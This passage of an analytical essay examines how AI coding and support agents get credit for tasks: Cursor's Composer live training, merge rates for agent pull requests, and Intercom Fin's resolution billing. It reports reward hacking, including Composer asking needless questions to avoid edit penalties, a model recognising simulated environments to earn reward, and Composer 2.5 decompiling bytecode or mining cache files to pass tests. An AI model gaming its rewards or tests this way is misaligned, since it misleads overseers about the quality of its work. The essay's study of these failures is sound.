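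Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative. If a broken call also earns −1, the attempt at −0.6 is again the better choice. Tab's reward has a similar zero for showing nothing, but Cursor chose it deliberately because an autocomplete tool is often right to show nothing, whereas an agent asked to fix a bug should usually try.

### Questions in place of edits

The second case was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the reward. Composer learned to avoid this penalty by asking clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky.

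Asking is often right, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. A well-designed reward would still, at some point, score a reasonable attempt above another question. Composer's reward never did, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Composer made edits less and less often, and the rate would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not intervened. Its engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. They do not say exactly what they changed.

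Reading individual conversations might not have revealed the problem, since each question could look sensible. The persistence of edits could even have improved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Composer receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones and makes an edit for each. Users keep 54 of the easy edits and 20 of the hard ones, so 74% persist. Now suppose Composer asks a question on 30 of the hard requests, and those users give up and write the code themselves. It makes 70 edits, of which users keep 54 easy ones and 5 hard ones, or 84%. Persistence has risen by ten percentage points while the number of useful edits has fallen from 74 to 59. To detect this, a company also has to count the requests that ended without an edit. (Intercom has a separate rule for clarifying questions from its support agent, Fin.)

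### Whether real users keep a model honest

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because it can exploit any part of the system that collects and interprets responses. They argue that hacks are still less likely to succeed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

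That last step is correct but circular, much like the extreme form of operationalism. Both of Composer's hacks were possible because the reward did not match what users wanted.

The comparison with simulations is better supported. Cassano says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks that earn more reward there, and a model trained on real sessions has no simulation to recognise. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, reports that live tests catch changes that look correct to an automatic grader but feel worse to developers. Composer's users can also run the code in their own projects, and they have more time than the evaluators had in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Many of them will complain if a button does nothing or the project no longer compiles.

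However, developers can't give timely feedback on faults that take weeks to appear. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose an edit introduces a slow memory leak that crashes a server a week later. The developer may not connect the crash with the edit. Even if they do, their complaint concerns an old checkpoint. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could have replaced the model more than 30 times by then. Cursor tries to train on responses to the current checkpoint because older data makes training harder and over-optimisation more likely.

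The two hacks are also weak evidence that users' reactions prevent reward hacking. Users' annoyance at the broken tool calls could not have corrected the model, because Cursor was discarding those examples. Too many questions may also have annoyed users, but not in a way that led the reward to discourage them. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report, but they do not describe any complaints from users. Cursor's engineers diagnosed both faults, and they diagnosed the excessive questions by tracking how often Composer edited code.

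Engineers can do the same without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a code base and was rewarded for passing tests. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring agents.

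Benchmark tests before each deployment add a further safeguard by checking correctness. Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, draws on real sessions by the company's engineers. Naman Jain explains that a tool traces committed code (code that a developer has saved to the project's history) back to the request that produced it. The request becomes the task and the committed code becomes the reference solution. The benchmark is therefore partly built from accepted work, although committing code takes more thought than pressing Tab. The benchmark can also leak into training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that an earlier snapshot of the company's code base was accidentally included in that model's training data and gave it an advantage on CursorBench.

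Frequent updates also make it harder for these tests to detect a gradual decline. A loss of 0.1 points per checkpoint would be too small to notice in one comparison, but with a new checkpoint every five hours, it would add up to more than three points in a week. Comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline. Jackson and colleagues do not say which version they use as the baseline.

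Jackson and colleagues do not report a direct test of their argument. Such a test would have experts look for faults in edits that users had accepted from checkpoints before and after live training, without knowing which checkpoint produced each edit. If the share of faulty edits stayed level or fell, the result would support their argument that users keep the model honest. Composer would be learning to produce mistakes that users overlook, as the models of Wen and colleagues did, if that share and the acceptance rate both rose.

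### How much the later models rely on users

Cursor's later reports give most of the credit to other kinds of training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in the same month as the account of live training, describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. This training rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, as well as style and communication. Engineers watched for odd habits and added rewards to discourage them. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, much as GitHub's completion model had padded its code.

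Cassano says that Cursor also uses live training, but that it can only improve a model that is already good, because people stop using a bad one and then there is no feedback to learn from. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied infrastructure for the training, calls live training the "cherry on top" and gives two more reasons to rely on simulation. The first is that a simulated task allows 16 or even 128 attempts at the same request, while a real user provides one, and the spread of results shows how reliable the model is. The second is that a strange experiment wastes some computing time in a simulation but spoils somebody's work in the live product.

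Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It also began inserting short written hints at the point where the model had gone wrong, because a single reward for a session with hundreds of tool calls does little to identify which call was the mistake. A user's verdict on a long session has the same limitation. Cursor did not mention rewards from live users in its announcement.

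Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. Training on records of these interactions is different from rewarding the model when a user is satisfied. For the reinforcement learning, engineers specified each problem and how to verify a solution. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours, and again does not mention users' responses. SpaceXAI may still be training on those responses, but it attributes the main advances to tasks with built-in checks.

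As tasks get longer, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Judging a finished feature is closer to judging whether the task is complete. But a developer who comes back after three hours to a two-thousand-line change has much more to inspect, and may try the feature once and read very little of the code.

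## Coding agents: a task counts when the pull request is merged

In most software teams, a developer or coding agent submits a change as a pull request, a proposed change to the code base. Someone with permission to alter the main version then either merges it, which adds it to that version, or closes it. Companies and researchers often consider a coding agent's task complete when its pull request is merged. Merging accepts a whole change, whereas pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion adds about a line.

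### Who merges, and what that person looks at

Maintainers look after a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. When reviewing a pull request, they normally read the lines it adds and removes, compare them with the description, and look at the results of the project's automatic tests. They also consider whether the change belongs in the project and whether other people will be able to work with the code later.

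Many projects let people skip these steps. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review.

The person who merges may also be the person who asked for the change. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them. Among merged fixes, that same person did the merging for 81% of Codex's, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Of these 306 self-merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a human. For example, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a Codex fix meant to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute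 it. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the data.

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them, but that can be the person who requested the work. In one case, Devin wrote a change to speed up the calculation of free appointment slots in the scheduling program Cal.com, and the maintainer who merged it appears to have requested it. A second maintainer had approved the change, so it did get an independent look, but nobody reported re-running the measurement behind the claimed drop in calculation time from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds.

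### Merge rates and why they are hard to compare

Most figures on agents' merge rates come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analysed the 33,596 pull requests in the dataset from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so today's agents may do better.

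| Agent | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| All | 33,596 | 71.5% |

Codex supplied almost two thirds of the total, and without it the overall rate drops to 51%. The rate also depends on how researchers treat undecided pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that 6.9% of the pull requests were still open when the data was collected, with a notably higher share for Copilot. Leaving out the open ones raises the overall rate to about 77%.

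Merge rates also vary by type of task. People merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to improve performance. At these rates, an agent that did equal amounts of documentation and performance work would have a merge rate of about 70%. If 90% of its work were documentation, the rate would be 81%, even though its code was no better.

Comparing agents is even harder because different people decide whether to merge their work. A developer who runs Codex can look at the result and merge it alone, while a Copilot pull request often waits for a maintainer who may not have wanted it. Nachuma and Zibran found that half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came in under an hour, while the median for Copilot was 13 hours. Merge rates also vary by project. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the merge rate was 33% in repositories that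 had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%.

The same problem affects comparisons with humans. In five repositories that received many pull requests from both groups, Qi and colleagues found that 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of humans'. Nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin. When someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the merge rates were almost identical, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Agents received that approval less often (35% against 53%), but much of the gap came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. Humans still got 61% of those merged, usually by merging them themselves, while agents got 12% merged.

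In one of these repositories, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated information. An automated reviewer commented after two minutes, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. If only merged pull requests count as completed tasks, the agent failed and the developer succeeded, although they proposed the same change.

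The number of unmerged pull requests is a poor measure of how many tasks failed. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 pull requests that were never merged and looked for the main reason each was not merged. In 38% of cases, no human had meaningfully engaged with the pull request, and 23% duplicated other work. Failed automatic tests or builds accounted for 17%, and the researchers classed only 3% as incorrect implementations. Some of the pull requests that nobody reviewed were probably incorrect too.

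### METR's test of the merge decision

In March 2026, METR published a study that removed several of these differences by having maintainers judge agents' work without knowing who had written it. The study used problems from SWE-bench Verified, which grades solutions with automatic tests. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or sets of code changes, covering 95 problems. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

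The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, but on old versions of their projects where the usual automatic checks no longer ran. METR told them that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since it had not told the agents to write any.

Reviewers can disagree about good work, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68 to express it as a share of the human result. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would merge its work on 24.5%. The adjusted merge rate is 36% (24.5 ÷ 0.68), which is 24 points below the test score.

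After adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even with the adjustment.

Some rejected patches did not solve the problem, and others solved it but broke something else. The tests had missed these false completions. Other rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A maintainer who will work with the code for years has a good reason to send such a patch back, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care.

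The maintainers in the study also rejected almost a third of the human patches, all of which someone had once considered good enough to merge. If those patches all count as complete, the 68% acceptance rate is an estimate of $a$, the share of completed tasks that reviewers accept. The estimate is rough, because a sample of 47 leaves a margin of about 13 points either way. The artificial setting may also have lowered it, since the code was old and the usual checks were missing. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% ready, so many of their objections concerned finishing touches. A different maintainer, or the same one on another day, might have merged some of the rejected patches.

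METR could not estimate $f$, the share of failures that reviewers accept, because its design took the maintainers' decisions as the standard. To check whether the tests had rejected good work, it had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a valid patch for only one of those problems.

The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable code.

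The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Test scores appeared to rise 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but this difference shrank and became statistically insignificant when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release. The study therefore gives little indication of how large the gap is now.

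### Fixes and reverts after the merge

Once a change is in the main version, people run it and build on it, and they find some of its faults. To detect these faults, researchers can search the project's history for a later pull request that fixes the change or a revert, which removes it.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes to merged agent pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. Their candidates were later pull requests that carried a "fix" label, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each candidate repaired something the earlier change had introduced. A human checked 60 cases that the model had called direct fixes and agreed with 54. Of 4,505 agent merges, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had one that passed the model's check, so most later fixes to the same files concerned something else.

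Over a shared period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, this means an agent's merge was about 1.6 times as likely to need one. The true rates are probably higher for both groups because the method misses slower fixes, fixes made in other files, and fixes included in larger changes. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merges, so counting merged pull requests can credit an agent for both the fault and the fix.

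Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured reverts over 90 days. Humans' merges had a revert rate of 11.5%. Codex's rate was clearly lower and Devin's was higher, while the other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
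| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Codex has the highest rate of follow-up fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. The two columns cover different sets of projects, and the fix rates for Claude Code and Cursor are based on only 63 and 153 merges. But the contrast may also reflect how people respond to faults. A developer working alone can merge a Codex change and ask Codex for a repair a few minutes later, while a larger team may prefer to revert a faulty change until someone has time to look at it.

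Kraishan's method is also indirect. It looks for commits (saved changes) that mention a revert in their message and touch the file the pull request changed most. It can count the removal of somebody else's change to that file, and it misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without mentioning a revert. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because a team may undo a working change during a redesign.

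### Faults that leave no trace in the history

Some merged changes contain faults but have not been fixed or reverted. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) checked 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They used SonarQube, which searches code for likely problems without running it, on each project before and after the merge. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one warning. Most warnings were about code that would be hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. The tool also flagged 48 bugs, nearly half of them function calls with the wrong number of inputs, which can crash a program.

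The study can't show that agents are worse than people, because a warning doesn't prove there is a fault and the study had no human fixes for comparison. Differences between agents mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for the size of the changes. The researchers still conclude that merging is an unreliable sign of code quality.

Qi and colleagues timed the code before and after each of 30 merged performance fixes, at three workload sizes. At the largest size, 18 fixes delivered the claimed improvement, three made the code faster but by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or slowed it down. The team chose fixes that included test changes and were practical to run, so these proportions may not hold for agents' performance fixes in general.

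The tests that came with the fixes were often too weak to show whether the fixes worked. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed there too. In another pull request, Copilot added a test that required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. Before the fix, the function took about 41 microseconds, so it could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

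Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed what the program did in ways that their descriptions did not mention. One replaced a step-by-step search through a list of keys in the java-util library with a faster method. The new method was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but it failed to find a key if someone had added the keys in descending order. The project later fixed this. The task was to make the search faster, so anyone who had only timed the search would have called the task complete.

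### When a company makes merges the target

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46. They call the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories.

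The data does not fit the most obvious form of cheating, which would have been to split each change into two, as with Copilot's suggestions. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and output rose when each developer began using AI but changed little on the date of the announcement. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes, although nobody measured how much the added code achieved.

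The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

Meanwhile, the company came to have 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Over the course of the study, a merge therefore became weaker evidence that a colleague had looked at the change.

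Merging more pull requests does not necessarily increase finished software by the same proportion. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Each release may contain more changes than before, which would explain some of the difference. Some of the extra code may also be waiting for testing or may never reach a user. A customer who asked for a feature cannot use it until the company releases it, even if the code has already been merged.

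### What a low revert rate can mean

A team reverts a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault and decides to remove the change instead of patching it. Two teams with very different code can therefore have the same revert rate.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 | 200 |
| Faults that someone notices within 90 days | 30 | 30 |
| Reverts | 20 | 20 |

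Both teams have a revert rate of 2%, but Team B has 170 unnoticed faults and Team A has 10. If Team B started checking more carefully, its revert rate would rise even though its code was no worse.

Codex's revert rate may be low because its changes are more reliable, perhaps because people give it well-defined tasks. It may also be low because people merge its changes without reading them and are slow to notice faults. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

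The flat revert rate at the company He and colleagues studied is somewhat stronger evidence. If weaker review had let many more serious faults through, customers and colleagues would still have run into some of them, and reverts should have risen. This reasoning works better for faults that visibly break something than for security flaws or code that will be hard to change later. The researchers had no incident records and acknowledge that their measures miss these problems. AI may also have made patching easier than reverting, which would lower the revert rate even if the number of faults stayed the same.

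A company can directly investigate how much its reviewers check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew. It proposes that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody could explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody understood it. This would expose a team that approves code it has not read, though people can understand a change well and still miss a fault in it.

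## Intercom's Fin: a ticket counts as resolved when the customer goes quiet

Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions on behalf of businesses, can get credit for a task when the customer does nothing, whereas someone has to click a button to merge a pull request. Its maker, Intercom, renamed itself Fin in May 2026. Salesforce agreed to buy the company a month later, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Businesses pay the company by result, so its definition of a resolved conversation affects their bills as well as their performance figures.

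### The rule

The help page for Fin defines two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks to speak to a person, the issue doesn't count as resolved.

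Either kind of resolution costs the business $0.99. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even if the original charge fell in an earlier billing period.

The rule relies on the judgement of the customer, who neither pays for Fin nor sees the bill. Most customers presumably don't know that a ticket counts as resolved when they leave, so they have no reason to correct the record when it is wrong.

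In March 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes", which include resolutions and what it calls procedure handoffs. In a procedure handoff, Fin follows steps written by the business and then passes the conversation to a person. Intercom argues in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that Fin now does much of the work on cases such as disputed transactions before a human confirms the result. A procedure handoff counts as an outcome when the procedure reaches its planned end, so it does not depend on the customer's acceptance.

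### Edge cases

Fin's help page also explains what happens in less obvious situations.

| Situation | How Fin records it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fin only returns a greeting | No resolution | None |
| A frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | Escalation | None |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | Abandoned | None |
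| A human colleague joins after Fin's answer, and the customer has not asked for more help | Resolution | $0.99 |
| A human colleague joins after the customer has asked for more help | Unresolved | None |
| Fin passes the customer to a person because a procedure tells it to | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| Fin passes the customer to a person because of a general escalation rule | Escalation | None |

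A frustrated customer's cost to the business depends on whether Fin detects the frustration. Intercom's *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (2025) describes a model that reads the conversation and decides whether Fin should answer, offer a human colleague or transfer the customer immediately. The model handles 90% of cases with over 98% accuracy, and a larger language model handles the rest. The accuracy figure covers every kind of decision, so it doesn't show how many angry customers the model misses. The model also can't detect a customer's frustration at a useless answer if the customer closes the window without replying.

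The rule about colleagues is less favorable to the business. A support worker may join because Fin's answer was wrong, and probably knows the company's policies better than the customer does, but the worker's opinion doesn't affect the charge. The opposite rule would be easy to abuse, though, because a business could avoid paying for good answers by having someone send a short message after each one.

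### Why answering pays better than asking

When a customer sends a vague message such as "my payment didn't work", Intercom earns nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, but it earns $0.99 if Fin gives a wrong answer and the customer gives up without replying.

| | Fin guesses immediately | Fin asks a question first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who never reply to the question | – | 25 |
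| Customers who get a correct answer and accept it | 40 | 60 |
| Customers who get a wrong answer and leave | 30 | 7 |
| Customers who get a wrong answer and ask for more help | 30 | 8 |
| Resolutions charged | 70 | 67 |
| Intercom's income | $69.30 | $66.33 |

When Fin asks questions first, it helps 20 more customers but earns Intercom $2.97 less, so Intercom has a financial incentive against asking. Cursor's Composer had the opposite incentive, which led it to ask too many questions.

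The company's incentive does not automatically become the model's. Intercom has not said that it trains Fin to maximise income, and its description of Fin's latest answering model lists asking for clarification "instead of guessing" as a feature. However, Pedro Tabacof, a machine learning scientist at Intercom, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge that the company had trained the models that find and rank help articles partly to maximise the resolution rate.

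Tabacof also said that how often Fin asks questions has a huge effect on some of the company's measures. When a new version lowers the resolution rate slightly, his team checks whether Fin is giving worse help or has only changed how often it asks. Without this check, a team could reject versions of Fin for asking sensible questions.

### Slower replies and more resolutions

In a late 2024 test, Intercom delayed Fin's replies by 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds in a random 10% of conversations. Intercom's *Slower Feels Smarter?* (2025) reports that the delays raised the resolution rate by up to two percentage points.

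Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, as the researchers had expected, because some people get tired of waiting and leave. Intercom notes that Fin may deliver an answer the customer never reads. A ticket can therefore count as resolved even if the customer left before the reply appeared.

Confirmed resolutions rose by about 0.4 points at the longer delays, although the researchers had expected them to fall. Two further experiments gave similar results. The researchers' best explanation is that a slower reply seems more human or more effortful, so people think better of it. The delay was not meant to change the answers, so the extra resolutions are poor evidence that Fin solved more problems.

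A resolution rate two points higher would earn Intercom $19.80 per 1,000 conversations, but the company still chose to make Fin faster. By March 2025, the median wait for a reply to start was seven seconds, 60% below its peak. When Intercom tests a faster version, it now adds an artificial delay for some customers to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of speed.

### How software reads "ok thanks"

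Confirmed resolutions depend on a model that interprets customers' replies. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) describes the model Intercom built for conversations in English. For each reply, it classifies whether the feedback is positive, negative or absent, whether the customer has asked a follow-up question, and whether the conversation is over. The model is given only Fin's latest turn and the customer's response, partly because Ribeiro thought more context might distract it. If a customer asks two questions at the start and says "ok" after Fin answers one, those two turns may not show that the other is still open.

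Ribeiro checked the classifier by having a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, label 5,000 exchanges. By Claude's labels, about 15% of the replies that the classifier called positive were not positive, and the classifier missed 23% of the negative ones. The language model that Intercom had been using had similar error rates, 14% and 23%. Claude may be wrong in some of the cases where the labels differ, and Ribeiro does not say how many of the errors would have changed a bill.

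The earlier model sometimes confused agreement with approval. In one exchange, Fin asked whether a customer wanted to provide more details, and the model took the reply "Ok" as praise for Fin's answer. In another, it read "Yes please" as positive feedback when the customer was accepting an offer to speak to a person. The new classifier got both right. Ribeiro points out that mistaking a reply for approval can leave the customer without help and charge the business for a failure, while missing real approval makes Fin keep working on a problem it has already solved.

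People say "ok thanks" when their problem is solved, but also out of politeness or before their next question, and better software can't remove that ambiguity. aestandante (2026) complained on Intercom's forum, in *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, that Fin was closing chats when customers wrote "got it" or "cool" before they had finished. The business had tried showing a button labelled "I still have some questions", but Fin closed the chat before customers could use it properly.

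A member of Fin's support team replied that Fin was working as expected. Fin can ask customers whether they still need help, but in a chat it asks only after they have been inactive for four minutes. That message doesn't count as an answer and doesn't affect whether the conversation is resolved, so the conversation can still become an assumed resolution if the customer ignores it.

### Complaints about assumed resolutions

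Several businesses have complained on the forum that Fin counts unsolved problems as resolved. These are individual reports, mostly from people who had a problem to discuss, so they cannot show how often this happens.

In May 2025, bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, described four weeks in which Fin took part in 40 support tickets and marked 16 as resolved. After reading them, bosbeest concluded that Fin had not solved nine of the 16. That would reduce the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%, which does not match its own counts.)

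The post also praised Intercom for announcing at a public event that a reply from a human colleague would cancel the charge. Intercom's representative answered that the announcement was a mistake and that the charge applied unless the customer asked for more help. bosbeest objected that the promise had appeared on a huge slide next to the chief product officer. The representative apologised and said the company was watching such feedback as it considered changes to how it measures resolutions. According to the current help page, Intercom still charges when a colleague joins without the customer asking for more help.

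Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, reported a wide gap between confirmed and assumed resolutions and said that many of the assumed ones were unresolved, usually on complex or personal questions. Wright wanted inactive customers to go to a human colleague, but an escalation rule meant to do this made Fin stop answering basic questions and send everyone to the support team. A workflow suggested by another forum member did not produce the expected list of conversations.

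Another business had a much better experience. In evidueMaker's discussion *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), one participant said that their company had about 2,000 conversations a month and had audited Fin's resolutions a few times, typically finding only a handful where the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer did not follow or did not like, and the company attributed the failure to the customer. But a customer who can't follow the instructions still has the problem, so a good answer does not always complete the task.

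### Intercom's case and the missing figures

Intercom has a reasonable case for its rule. The company publishes the definition, including cases that make the company look bad, and reverses a charge when a customer reopens the conversation. It doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person, or when Fin transfers someone because it detects frustration. Charging per message would make businesses pay for all of Fin's failures, and counting only confirmed resolutions would leave Intercom unpaid whenever a satisfied customer left without saying so.

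Tabacof acknowledges that the company cannot measure real resolutions exactly. He also warns that deflection, the industry's term for keeping customers away from human staff whether or not they get help, can raise the count. His team therefore looks at positive feedback and satisfaction surveys alongside the resolution rate.

Intercom is less careful in its marketing. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", and advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts inactivity timeouts. Under the published rule, Fin itself counts a timeout as a resolution after 24 hours if its last message was an answer.

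How much this matters depends on how many resolutions are assumed because the customer stopped replying. Intercom lets each business see its own confirmed and assumed rates, but does not appear to have published the split across all businesses. Its average resolution rate was 67% in March 2026, and the company was advertising 76% by June. Suppose that, out of every 100 problems, customers confirm 20 resolutions, Intercom assumes another 56, and a quarter of those 56 are false. Fin would then have solved 62% of the problems. With a different split or error rate, the figure could be much closer to 76% or much further from it.

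Fin's resolutions also appear to have no public, independent audit. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk, a competitor, has a separate AI model check each of its own resolutions, although that model also belongs to Zendesk.

Comparisons over time also need care, because Intercom changed the denominator of the resolution rate in the summer of 2026. According to Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics*, the rate now leaves out conversations in which Fin had no chance to answer, for example because the customer asked for a person first. In Sher's example, Fin is active in 750 of a business's 1,000 conversations, has the chance to answer in 500, and resolves 250. The resolution rate is 33% (250 ÷ 750) under the old formula and 50% (250 ÷ 500) under the new one.

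The new figure better measures how well Fin does when it has the chance to answer. It also makes Fin look more successful even though Fin resolves no more conversations, so a business comparing May with August should use the recalculated figures, which go back to October 2025. The bill and the share of all conversations that Fin resolves (25% in the example) have not changed.

### How Intercom judges its own models

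Intercom itself gives more weight to confirmed resolutions than to assumed ones. Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, interviewed Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, who calls confirmed resolutions "hard" and assumed ones "soft". Reid expects their ratio to stay roughly constant whenever the model changes. A new model that produced many more soft resolutions but no more hard ones might only be better at making people leave.

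This check would catch crude deflection, but the delay experiment suggests it could miss a subtler form. In that experiment, the total rose by up to 2 points and confirmed resolutions by about 0.4, so assumed resolutions rose roughly four times as much. If Fin's normal ratio of assumed to confirmed resolutions is near four to one, the check would have found nothing unusual.

Intercom began using Apex 1.0, its first model for writing Fin's answers, in March 2026. Fin's announcement, *The age of vertical models is here*, promoted Apex mainly for its resolution rate, which counts assumed resolutions. At a large gaming business, the rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. Intercom also reported that Apex had a 2.8% higher resolution rate than the latest general-purpose models and produced 65% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apex was also faster than its predecessor,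 but faster replies had tended to lower the resolution rate, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

For Apex 2.0, the company emphasizes stricter measures, reporting 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. A separate model for procedures had 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 5. Confirmed resolutions are better evidence than silence because the customer has responded. But without the starting levels, outsiders cannot tell how many more problems the new models solved. If 200 of every 1,000 customers had confirmed a resolution with Apex 1.0, about 217 would do so with Apex 2.0. Some of the extra 17 might have been just as satisfied with Apex 1.0 but said nothing.

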